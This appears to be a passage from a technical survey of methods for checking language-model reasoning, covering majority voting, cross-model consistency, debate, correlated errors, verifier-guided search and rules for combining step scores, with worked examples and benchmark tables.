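In a small example, five traces address what to do first with a laptop at 2% battery when the charger is at hand. In two traces, the answer is to plug it in, for nearly the same reasons. The other three conclude that the screen should be dimmed, but two of them rely on the made-up claim that charging at 2% damages the battery, and the third has a gap in its argument. A majority vote selects dimming the screen, while GraphEval selects the trace with the most support from the others, in which the answer is to plug in the charger.

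The numbers in this example are inconsistent. The paper gives 0.10 as the distance between the two good traces, 0.59 as the largest distance, and 0.59 as the average of all ten. An average can't equal the largest value when one of the values is smaller. At least one figure must be wrong, but the example doesn't show which.

The researchers also compared questions that only GraphEval got right with questions that only a majority vote got right. Averaged over three models and six sets of questions, the reasoning was sound in 71.8% of the first group and 46.9% of the second. But GraphEval reduced the overall accuracy of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, by as much as nine percentage points on medical questions. It improved DeepSeek R1's accuracy on five of the six sets.

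The method's main weakness is that it can't distinguish a sound consensus from one error repeated many times. When the researchers replaced all the traces for a question with near-copies of one of them, the coherence score rose to about 0.9 on every question set. It would rise this way whether the copied trace was right or wrong. In the laptop example, if all three bad traces had given the same invented reason in similar words, GraphEval would probably have chosen one of them.

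### Comparing different models

Asking a different model may expose an error that one model would repeat. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, present FINCH-ZK, a system that checks a response this way without any outside source. It rewords the question in several ways and sends the versions to several models. A judge model then compares each sentence of the original response with each new response, scoring 0 if the new response supports the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it, and 0.5 if it does neither. A sentence with a high average score counts as contradicted, and one such sentence is enough to fail the whole response.

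Of the 847 responses that people had checked, FINCH-ZK caught only 53.2% of the flawed ones, though 83.8% of those it flagged contained an error. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 65.1. The score was 62.0 when all the new responses came from one model, so using several models helped only a little. Generating more responses did not reliably raise the score, which was 66.7 with five per question and 64.5 with twenty.

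FINCH-ZK can also rewrite the sentences it flags. This raised Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 71.7% to 75.8%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 68.2% to 76.8%.

### Debate or a simple vote

In multi-agent debate, several models, or copies of one model, answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. After a few rounds, the system usually takes the most common answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether the discussion adds anything to a vote on the first answers. They used five copies of a model and seven sets of questions:

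| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of nine debate set-ups | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate sometimes greatly reduced accuracy. On simple arithmetic, the Qwen copies scored 99% by voting, 76% after two rounds of debate in which each copy saw every answer, and 67% after three.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model. It works as if each copy had a bag of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, a copy draws a ball at random and puts it back. It then adds a ball of the matching colour for each answer it sees. If 60% of the balls in every bag have the right colour, on average 60% of the added balls will too, so the expected share stays at 60%. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale. A single debate can drift towards the truth or away from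 it, but these changes average out to zero.

This model assumes that the copies only count answers and never judge the arguments behind them. The result no longer holds if good arguments persuade the copies more than bad ones, as people who favour debate expect. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory in which one response that strongly fits the correct idea makes right answers more likely in the next round. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that debate can help if the copies give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. More varied first answers can also help, because they make it more likely that at least one copy starts out right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that have learned to criticize other answers accurately.

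All three arguments hold only if the copies can recognize a better answer. Choi and colleagues supplied this ability artificially by never letting a copy abandon a right answer. Average accuracy rose to about 83%, but this method requires knowing the answers in advance. A practical version, in which copies sometimes adopted the majority's answer, reached about 76%, no better than a simple vote.

One exception was a debate on medical questions between copies playing roles such as doctor and psychologist, which scored up to 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for a vote. On school mathematics with a similar mix of roles, the vote scored 93.7% and the debate 89.0%. These were small models, and stronger ones may judge arguments better, but a system that uses debate should still have to outperform a vote on the first answers.

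### Can coherent beliefs be cut off from reality?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether coherence is a reason to believe something. According to coherence theories of justification, a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. The isolation objection is that beliefs can fit together perfectly without having anything to do with the world. For example, two novels can each be coherent and still contradict each other.

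Laurence BonJour defended a coherence theory in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He answered the objection by requiring a justified set of beliefs to keep taking in observations, which the person does not infer from other beliefs. If the set still stays coherent for a long time, he argued, the best explanation is that it is roughly true. BonJour later gave up the theory. Even by its standard, a model that only compares its own answers does not do enough, because it takes in nothing new from the world.

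Another reply is that agreement between independent witnesses is evidence even if none of them is very reliable. C. I. Lewis made this argument in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that he is guilty is 30%. If a second witness independently names him too, it rises to 62%, and a third raises it to 86%. The probability rises because witnesses who make mistakes independently will rarely name the same innocent person.

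Erik Olsson concluded in *Against Coherence* (2005) that this reply needs two conditions. First, each witness must have some credibility alone. If all three had picked names at random, their agreement would leave the probability at 10%. BonJour had claimed that agreement could be evidence even without this condition. Second, the witnesses must be independent. If the second and third only repeat what the first told them, the probability stays at 30%.

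Olsson also proved that, even when both conditions hold, no informative measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal. So a high score from a system such as GraphEval is not a probability of being right. To turn agreement into a probability, a verifier also needs to know how often each witness is wrong and how often they are wrong at the same time.

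### How shared errors weaken agreement

Bayes' rule shows how much agreement is worth. If two models both accept a claim, then

odds after = odds before × P(both accept | claim is true) ÷ P(both accept | claim is false).

Shared errors raise the last probability. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as

P(both accept | claim is false) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

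where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two models accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is zero, one model's errors are no guide to the other's.

Suppose each model accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and a claim starts at even odds. One acceptance raises its probability to 80%. The table shows what a second acceptance adds, assuming the same correlation for true claims as for false ones:

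| Correlation | Both accept a false claim | Probability that a claim both accept is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 94.1% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 89.3% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 87.7% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 80.0% |

If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.36, the chance that an accepted claim is false is about 12%, twice what it would be if the errors were independent. The second model provides no additional check when the correlation is 1.

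Gorbett and colleagues measured the two middle values in open models, using simple classifiers that derive a verdict from a model's internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

Other studies have found substantial correlations using different measures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so using better models doesn't necessarily make their errors more independent.

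*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't identify which one.

Language models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

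A standard formula converts a correlation into an equivalent number of independent opinions. If n estimates all have the same correlation ρ with each other, they are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.591 between different models. Thirty estimates were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and no number of further estimates could raise this above 1/0.591, or about 1.7. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judge models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges when they classified how pairs of sentences relate.

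Some of this correlation may not come from the models. If an answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly will all appear to make the same mistake. Some questions also have a wrong option that anyone might be tempted to pick.

Using models from different families helps less than the correlations suggest. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, pairs of models from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another type of classifier, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families was slightly worse. A more accurate second model may therefore be better than a less accurate one from another family.

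Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose that in 100 such pairs, both models accept the false claim 10 times, and in 6 of those cases they both accept the true one as well. The contradictions reveal those 6 errors. In the other 4 cases, both models reject the true claim, so each model's answers are consistent and the two models agree. Finding those errors requires an external check, such as comparing the two numbers directly.

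## Sampling many answers and combining them with step checks

Self-consistency sampling is the simplest consistency check, since it needs only one model and one question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this method, which works as follows:

1. Prompt the model to reason before it answers.
2. Draw m traces. The model picks each word at random according to its probabilities, instead of always taking the likeliest, so the traces differ.
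3. Set the reasoning aside and count the final answers.

In symbols, the winner is the answer a with the highest count

c(a) = Σ 1(aᵢ = a), summed over i from 1 to m,

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if trace i ends in a and 0 otherwise.

The method relies on correct reasoning reaching the same answer by different routes, while mistakes lead to different answers. In one test question, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM 540B always chose the most likely next word, it left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled traces reached the correct answer of 25, one by calculating 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. With 40 samples per question, PaLM's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

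### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. A vote over five samples is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

Majority voting strengthens a model's existing tendency to get a question right or wrong. If each sample independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote over five samples is right about 68% of the time, but at 40% the vote is right only about 32% of the time. With 25 samples, these figures become about 85% and 15%.

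The probability p applies to a single question. A model with an average accuracy of 60% might get six questions in ten right every time and the other four wrong every time. Voting would then change nothing. The correlated errors described earlier similarly limit the benefit of voting among different models.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If it appears in 40% of samples and the rest are spread over many wrong answers, a large enough vote will almost certainly pick it. But if 45% of samples agree on one wrong answer, more samples make that answer more likely to win. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A vote over 10,000 samples was no more accurate than a vote over 50.

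Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the share of samples that agreed, so a split vote is a useful sign that the majority answer may be wrong.

### What voting ignores and what it needs

Voting on sampled answers doesn't check the reasoning behind them. Wang and colleagues asked a model whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. One sampled trace correctly answered no, but it gave populations of 88,000 for Albany, Georgia, and 95,000 for Albany, New York, which the researchers note are not quite right. Its answer counted as much as any other in the vote. Someone who needs a sound argument as well as an answer still has to choose a trace and check it.

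Voting also needs answers that a program can match, and essays and plans usually have no short final answer to compare. Matching two replies of "25" is easy, but the program must also treat "1/2" and "0.5" as the same answer, and complicated formulas are harder to match. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a model to judge whether differently written answers are equivalent, and accepts the most common answer only if it gets at least five of eight votes.

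Choosing among sampled answers can't help when none of them is right. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open reasoning models and drew 16 responses to each. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases. A perfect verifier choosing among the responses could therefore have raised accuracy only to 87.7%.

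### Weighting finished traces or steering new ones

A verifier can help after the traces are finished or while the model is writing them.

**Weighting finished traces.** In a verifier-weighted vote, each trace s gets a score v(s), and each answer gets the total score of the traces that reach it. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) writes this as

V(a) = Σ v(sᵢ), summed over the traces that end in a.

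Suppose three traces answer 12, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two answer 15, with scores of 0.8 and 0.9. The answer 12 wins a plain vote, but 15 wins a vote weighted by score, 1.7 to 0.6. If the verifier scores individual steps, a trace's score can be their product, average or minimum.

Weighting sampled answers can't produce an answer that no trace reached, but a verifier that scores partial traces can steer the model before it finishes. The usual method is beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial traces, extends each in several ways, scores the extensions, and keeps only the best.

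*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how each approach fails. In one problem, a hexagon inscribed in a circle of radius 5 has four sides of length 6, and the task is to find the length of the other two, which are equal. One sampled trace wrongly assumed that the four known sides span half the circle. The verifier scored that step only 0.179, but by then the trace was complete. All the other sampled traces were wrong too, so weighting couldn't help.

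In another problem, each term of a sequence is twice the previous term plus one, and the solution requires an argument about prime numbers. Beam search listed the terms one by one up to the 21st. The verifier scored nearly every step at 1.000 because each was correct, but the trace never reached the required argument.

### Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency

Fadeeva and colleagues' own method, VGSC, steers each trace but keeps the traces independent. It aims to draw each complete trace y with a probability proportional to

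P(y) × V(y)^α.

P(y) is the probability that the generator, the model writing the traces, would produce y unaided. V(y) is the verifier's estimate of the probability that every step is correct, found by multiplying the step scores. The exponent α sets how much influence the verifier has. If α is 0, it has none. If α is 1 and the verifier's estimates are accurate, the result is the same mix of traces as the generator's output with the incorrect ones removed. Larger values favour high-scoring traces more strongly.

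Sampling from this target directly would require scoring every possible trace. The researchers show that it can be done one step at a time, if the probability of each next step is proportional to the product of three factors:

- the generator's own probability of writing the step
- the step's correctness score V, raised to the power α
- the expected score of the rest of the trace if it continues from there.

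The last factor addresses the problem of correct steps that lead nowhere. Calculating it exactly would mean trying out many continuations at every step, so the researchers use a second scoring model to predict the chance of reaching the right answer. Calling this prediction Q, the method works as follows:

1. The generator proposes a next step.
2. The method accepts the step with probability w = (V × Q)^α.
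3. If it rejects the step, the generator proposes another, up to five in total. If all five fail, the method picks one of them at random, with chances proportional to w/(1 − w).
4. The chosen step joins the trace, and the process repeats until the trace is complete.
5. After producing five traces this way, the method takes a plain vote on their answers.

Suppose two candidate steps both have a correctness score of 0.9, but their predicted chances of success are 0.8 and 0.5. With α = 1, the method accepts the first with probability 72% and the second with probability 45%. With α = 10, these probabilities fall to about 3.7% and 0.03%. The first step is then about 110 times as likely to be accepted as the second, but the method usually rejects both.

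With α = 10, which gave the best average accuracy, the method rejected all five proposals at about 67% of steps. The random pick in step 3 then strongly favours the highest-scoring candidate if the scores differ as much as in this example. At this setting, the method may therefore be closer to choosing the best of five than its description suggests. Unlike beam search, though, it never discards one trace in favour of another.

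### What the extra accuracy costs

Fadeeva and colleagues tested the methods on two sets of mathematics problems and one set each of science questions, commonsense questions and logic puzzles. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model from 2024, and the verifier had 7 billion parameters. The compute figures are per-problem estimates for one of the mathematics sets, in teraFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations).

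| Method | Average accuracy | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 47.9% | 2 |
| Plain vote, 25 samples | 56.2% | 45 |
| Verifier-weighted vote, 25 samples | 59.4% | 253 |
| Beam search using step scores | 46.0% | 339 |
| Beam search using predicted success, then a vote | 60.7% | 217 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 63.1% | 290 |

Beam search using step scores did slightly worse than a single sample and used more than 150 times the compute. With both scores and a final vote, beam search reached 60.8%. Most of VGSC's lead over the basic version therefore comes from predicting success and voting, and only about two points come from how it chooses steps.

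VGSC's lead over weighted voting also depends on how each method is set up. The version of weighted voting in the table multiplies each trace's step scores, and using the lowest step score instead raised its average from 59.4% to 61.1%. VGSC's 63.1% is the best result from four settings of α, all tried on the same test questions.

VGSC used more than six times as much compute as the plain vote, mostly to run the verifier. This estimate assumes that the two scoring models share most of their calculations, but the researchers ran them separately, which would take about 470 teraFLOPs by the same formula.

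Using a better generator improved accuracy with less compute. The researchers also tested Gemma3 4B. With a plain vote over five samples, its published scores average 64.7% on the same five sets. That is higher than VGSC achieved with the smaller model, and it took about 35 teraFLOPs.

The benefit of VGSC varied with the models too. With Llama 3.2 3B as the generator, its best average was 63.3%, compared with 55.3% for weighted voting, but VGSC used more than twice the compute. With Gemma3 4B, the two methods scored 70.4% and 70.2% with about the same compute. With the original Qwen generator and a much smaller verifier, VGSC scored 56.2% and generated about a quarter less text than a plain vote over 25 samples, which scored 55.5%.

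These scores count right answers, so they can hide bad reasoning. One question asked whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It would, because it falls between them alphabetically. The verifier, trained on mathematics, gave higher scores to traces that treated the guide words as topics and concluded that pink was unrelated, so both the weighted vote and VGSC answered no.

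The plain vote produced the right answer, "yes", but not through correct reasoning about guide words. One trace concluded that "pink" would not be on the page and then selected "yes" anyway. The verifier scored this trace 0.001, which was fair given its reasoning, even though the low score counted against the right answer.

### Why searching harder can lower accuracy

The highest of many imperfect scores tends to be an overestimate. If 100 people guess every answer on a multiple-choice exam, the top mark will be well above average, although nobody knew any of the answers. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to beam search.

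They imagine n candidate steps, of which one is right. Each score is the step's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and the right step is better than the others by Δ. With many candidates, the highest score among the wrong steps is inflated by about

σ√(2 ln(n − 1)).

This inflation grows with the number of candidates, while the right step's advantage stays the same. The two are equal when

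n = 1 + exp(Δ² ÷ 2σ²).

This gives about 8 candidates if the advantage is twice the noise, and about 91 if it is three times the noise. A modest improvement in the verifier therefore allows a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues treat this number as the point beyond which search may do harm, but their model alone doesn't show that. As long as the right step has any advantage, choosing the top-scoring step will find it more often than choosing at random, however many candidates there are. Search can do worse than no search only if some wrong steps get scores that are systematically too high or unusually variable. The verifier that gave nearly perfect scores to a list of sequence terms is an example. A wider search gives the generator more chances to produce such steps, and beam search then keeps them.

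In the experiments, the effect of beam search on accuracy depended heavily on how steps were scored. The researchers tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. When they scored steps by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the model, going from a single sample to a beam of four lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points and Mistral's by 3.9, and left Qwen's almost unchanged. When they used a trained process reward model instead, the same search raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. They tested no beam wider than four, so these results don't show at what width accuracy would stop improving.

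Fadeeva and colleagues found that beam search with a trained step scorer began to get worse at a width of about three on science questions and five on olympiad mathematics, on samples of 100 problems. It held up better on the set most like the scorer's training data.

### Results with stronger models

Zhao and colleagues tested a combination that uses more compute with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model in 2024. The model wrote 200 solutions to each problem and judged each one up to 50 times. Before judging a solution, it rewrote it as a formal theorem and proof, which made errors easier to find. It chose the solution with the highest average score. If the top solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs.

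This approach solved 8 of the 15 AIME problems, compared with 4 for a vote over the same number of samples and 1 for a single attempt. On a set of 140 reasoning puzzles, it solved 97, compared with 75 for the vote. On 500 problems from the MATH collection, the gain was small, from 460 to 467, and came entirely from the pairwise comparisons, without which the score was 457.

Voting can miss a right answer that appears in few of the samples. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the wrong answer, 1, and only one gave the right answer, 601. The model scored that solution 0.98 and none of the solutions ending in 1 above 0.36. A weighted vote would probably still have chosen 1, since even an average score of 0.05 would have given it a total of 6.2, compared with 0.98 for 601. Choosing the single highest-scoring solution can recover a rare right answer, but it relies more on the verifier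 and is more vulnerable to inflated scores.

More samples also made checking more accurate. A larger pool is more likely to contain a clearly argued correct solution, which is easier to recognize than a sloppy one. Splitting solutions into parts and checking the parts in separate conversations made the verdicts worse. On a set of hard MATH problems, it raised the share of correct solutions rejected from 14% to 19% and the share of wrong ones accepted from 17% to 23%, so the verifier again did better with more context.

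The full procedure cost about $650 per question at the time. Discarding weak solutions early reduced this to about $200, and using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier reduced it to $12. With the cheaper verifier, the system still solved 7 of the AIME problems, but on MATH it did slightly worse than the plain vote.

PRISM, a method from March 2026, combines step scores with repeated rewriting. (*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* describes a different method with the same name.) PRISM starts with ten traces and improves them over five rounds. In each round, the model scores the steps of every trace, replaces weak traces with copies of strong ones if the scores are too uneven, and proposes a revision of each trace. PRISM accepts any revision that scores at least as well as the original, and occasionally a worse one to keep the search from getting stuck. After the last round,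 it takes a score-weighted vote.

The developers used the open model gpt-oss-20b as both generator and verifier. They tested it on two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT, and on 120 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. The last column gives the estimated cost of running all three sets.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 58.9% | 44.4% | 59.7% | $0.08 |
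| Plain vote, ten samples | 76.7% | 58.9% | 65.8% | $0.87 |
| Score-weighted vote, ten samples | 77.8% | 59.7% | 64.7% | $1.01 |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation, then a plain vote | 87.8% | 77.8% | 68.6% | $4.03 |
| PRISM | 90.0% | 75.4% | 71.4% | $6.76 |

Adding step scores to the vote made almost no difference, so the gains came from rewriting the traces. Recursive Self-Aggregation, which repeatedly merges groups of traces into new ones without step scores, did about as well as PRISM on mathematics and used less compute. PRISM's lead of about three points in science is the clearest sign that step scores helped. A single sample from the larger gpt-oss-120b scored 77.8%, 68.9% and 69.7%, so a bigger model could also provide much of PRISM's gain.

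### When to vote and when to check steps

If a model already answers nearly every question of a given kind correctly, one sample is usually enough. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) found that combining 15 samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its score on MATH problems from 98% to 99.6%, at about 15 times the cost. For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 20 samples improved accuracy on questions about Wikipedia articles by 0.4 percentage points, or one question out of 250. In both cases, another model picked the most consistent answer instead of the samples being put to a plain vote.

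Voting is most useful when the model is often right but unreliable, its mistakes vary, and it is easy to tell whether two answers match. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten samples, which usually give most of the improvement. When the samples disagree, the question is a good candidate for closer checking.

It makes sense to try a better model before building a verifier. Ma and Zhang tested letting a second model overrule the first model's vote. This sometimes helped a weak model, but no combination clearly outperformed the stronger model alone, even when the stronger model had only eight samples.

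They also had the original model write programs to solve the problem, which is worthwhile when the answer can be computed. They replaced the voted answer only if enough programs gave the same answer and it differed from the vote. Requiring five matching programs out of eight corrected about 2.8 answers per 100 and made about 0.7 correct answers wrong. Requiring six corrected about 2.6 and made none wrong. Eight more rounds of ordinary reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result.

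Step checks are more likely to be worth the extra compute when right answers are rare but recognizable, as with the AIME problem, and when the verifier has done well on similar questions. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) examines how to divide a fixed compute budget between writing solutions and checking them. A fair test of a verifier therefore compares it with a plain vote that uses the same amount of compute.

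Dalal and colleagues recommend a small trial before widening a beam search. If keeping two partial traces is no better than taking a single sample, a wider search probably won't help. A tiny gap between the best scores is another warning sign. In one biology test using perplexity, the top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of selections, so the choice between them was close to random.

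If the reasoning itself matters, voting on sampled answers is never enough, and a person or program must also check the steps behind an answer. Sampling can still help decide which answer to check first.

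## Deciding whether to accept the reasoning

After checking a trace, a verifier may mistakenly accept flawed reasoning (a false acceptance) or reject correct reasoning (a false rejection). Making the verifier stricter usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so the right level of strictness depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Suppose a trace has probability p of being sound, a false acceptance costs A, and a false rejection costs R. Accepting the trace has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × R. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

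p > A ÷ (A + R).

If accepting an unsound trace is as bad as rejecting a sound one, the verifier should accept any trace that is more likely sound than not. If accepting an unsound trace is nine times as bad, the trace needs to be at least 90% likely to be sound. Sending the trace to a person is worthwhile when the burden of review is smaller than the expected harm of accepting the trace and that of rejecting it, which is most likely when the probability that the trace is sound is near the threshold.

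Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, argue that when a model reasons step by step, accepting a wrong step is often worse than rejecting a correct one. Later steps can build on the wrong step and amplify the error, whereas after rejecting a correct step the system can have the model try again.

### Combining the verdicts on steps

The simplest rule rejects a trace if any step fails. This suits a proof, which one invalid step can ruin, but false rejections add up over a long trace. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calculates that a verifier that wrongly rejects 0.1% of correct steps will accept a correct 60-step proof about 94% of the time. By the same formula, a verifier that wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps will accept the proof about 55% of the time. The rule works better if it ignores steps that the answer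 doesn't depend on, such as those in an abandoned line of reasoning.

Many verifiers give each step a score instead of a pass or fail, and the way a system combines these scores can change which trace it prefers. Here are two invented traces:

| Rule | Ten steps, all scored 0.95 | Three steps, scored 0.99, 0.70 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.69 |
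| Geometric mean | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Only the product favours the shorter trace. The geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, removes this effect of length.

Multiplying the step scores is correct if each score is an accurate probability that its step is right, given that the earlier steps are. Longer arguments then tend to score lower because they have more chances to go wrong. But small inaccuracies in the scores compound. If a verifier gives 0.97 to steps that are certainly correct, a flawless 60-step trace gets a total of only 0.16. Leaving out a step also raises the product, as long as the other scores stay the same, so a trace with a gap can score higher than the complete version.

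In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) tested how much this matters when a system picks one of 32 traces. He deleted a step from one trace, replaced another candidate with the shortened copy, and recorded whether the system's choice changed. Across all 14 combinations of seven scoring models and two sets of mathematics problems, the choice changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean, by an average of 9.6 percentage points (range 0.7 to 26.7).

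The rule had much less effect on final answers. With the original traces and a scorer from the Qwen family, choosing traces by the product or by the geometric mean gave 447 right answers on 500 school mathematics problems. On 500 harder problems, the product gave 372 and the geometric mean 369. Yet the two rules selected different traces for 121 of the easier problems and 216 of the harder ones, so the choice of rule matters more to someone who will read the reasoning than to someone who only wants the answer.

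Researchers have not settled on one rule for combining the scores of individual steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follows earlier papers in multiplying the step scores from some process reward models and taking the lowest score from others. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the average was slightly better than the lowest score at picking right answers, but adopted the lowest score because a single error invalidates a proof. However, the lowest score does not distinguish a trace with one doubtful step from a trace with ten.

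### Judging all the steps together

These rules combine verdicts that the verifier has already reached. Another approach is to look for the set of verdicts that makes the most sense as a whole. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, do this by treating the correctness of each step as a hidden variable. For a question x, a trace z and its correct answer y*, they score a set of true/false labels v as

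R(v) = P(v | x, z) × P(y* | x, z, v).

The first factor is the probability a language model assigns to the labels. The second is the probability it assigns to the correct answer given the labels.

Suppose a trace reads, "All the guides speak French. Ana is a guide. So Ana speaks French," but the correct answer is that she doesn't. The model might give a probability of 50% to labelling all three statements true, but only 2% to the correct answer given those labels, for a score of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. It might give only 10% to labelling the first and last statements false, but 90% to the correct answer given those labels, for a score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The second set of labels gets the higher score, although the model initially gave it a lower probability.

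A trace with N steps has 2ᴺ possible sets of labels, too many to try when N is large. The method, Veracity Search, starts with a good guess and then flips one label at a time. Like Internal Coherence Maximization, it keeps every change that raises the score and some that lower it.

Kim and colleagues compared this search with four ways of simply asking the model for the labels. All the methods had access to the correct answer. The table shows the average share of steps that Qwen3-8B labelled correctly:

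| Method | Logic puzzles | School mathematics | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label all steps at once | 68.3% | 65.0% | 53.4% |
| Label steps in order, using earlier verdicts | 66.7% | 61.7% | 50.9% |
| Majority of 50 sets of labels | 69.2% | 65.4% | 53.3% |
| Reason first, then label | 38.4% | 69.5% | 59.0% |
| Veracity Search | 94.5% | 75.1% | 93.1% |

Using earlier verdicts to judge later steps did not help here, perhaps because an early mistake can lead the model to misjudge every step that follows. The search can revise an early verdict. The search's advantage was smaller in mathematics, where finding an arithmetic error does not reveal the right result.

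In practice, a verifier rarely knows the correct answer, so a second version was trained on labels from the search to work without it. On new logic puzzles, it labelled about 95% of steps correctly, including in puzzles longer than those it was trained on.

Most of these tests used traces that the researchers had corrupted on purpose, and errors that models make naturally may be harder to find. The search is also less reliable when a right answer comes from bad reasoning. A false premise such as "every animal that lives in the sea is a mammal" makes the correct answer about whales more likely, so the score may favour labelling the premise true.

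### Checking the same trace several times

A verifier can also check a whole trace repeatedly. Suppose one pass catches the flaw in a flawed trace 40% of the time and wrongly rejects 2% of correct traces. If five passes are independent, the result depends on how many of them must report a fault before the system rejects the trace:

| Rule | Flawed traces rejected | Correct traces rejected |
|---|---|---|
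| One pass | 40% | 2% |
| Any of five passes | 92% | 10% |
| At least two of five | 66% | 0.4% |
| A majority of five | 32% | Less than 0.01% |

The figures in the second row are 1 − 0.6⁵ and 1 − 0.98⁵. A majority vote catches fewer flaws than a single pass because each pass is more likely to miss a flaw than to find it. Rejecting the reasoning if any pass reports a fault works well here because false alarms are rare. Requiring two passes to report a fault is a reasonable compromise when false rejections are a serious problem.

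Real passes are not independent, and some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose a pass catches half of the flaws 70% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. The average is still 40%, but five passes catch about 70% of flaws, not the 92% that independent passes would catch. If every pass catches the same 40% of flaws, repeating it takes more compute but adds no evidence, as *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) notes. Changing how the votes are counted doesn't solve this either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that no way of weighting its nine judges could produce a third independent vote.

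### Pessimistic verification

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reject a mathematical proof if the model reports any fault in it. They reason that a model often overlooks errors but usually has a sound explanation when it reports one. In their tests, adding more passes made almost no difference with majority voting, but kept improving the results when any reported fault led to rejection.

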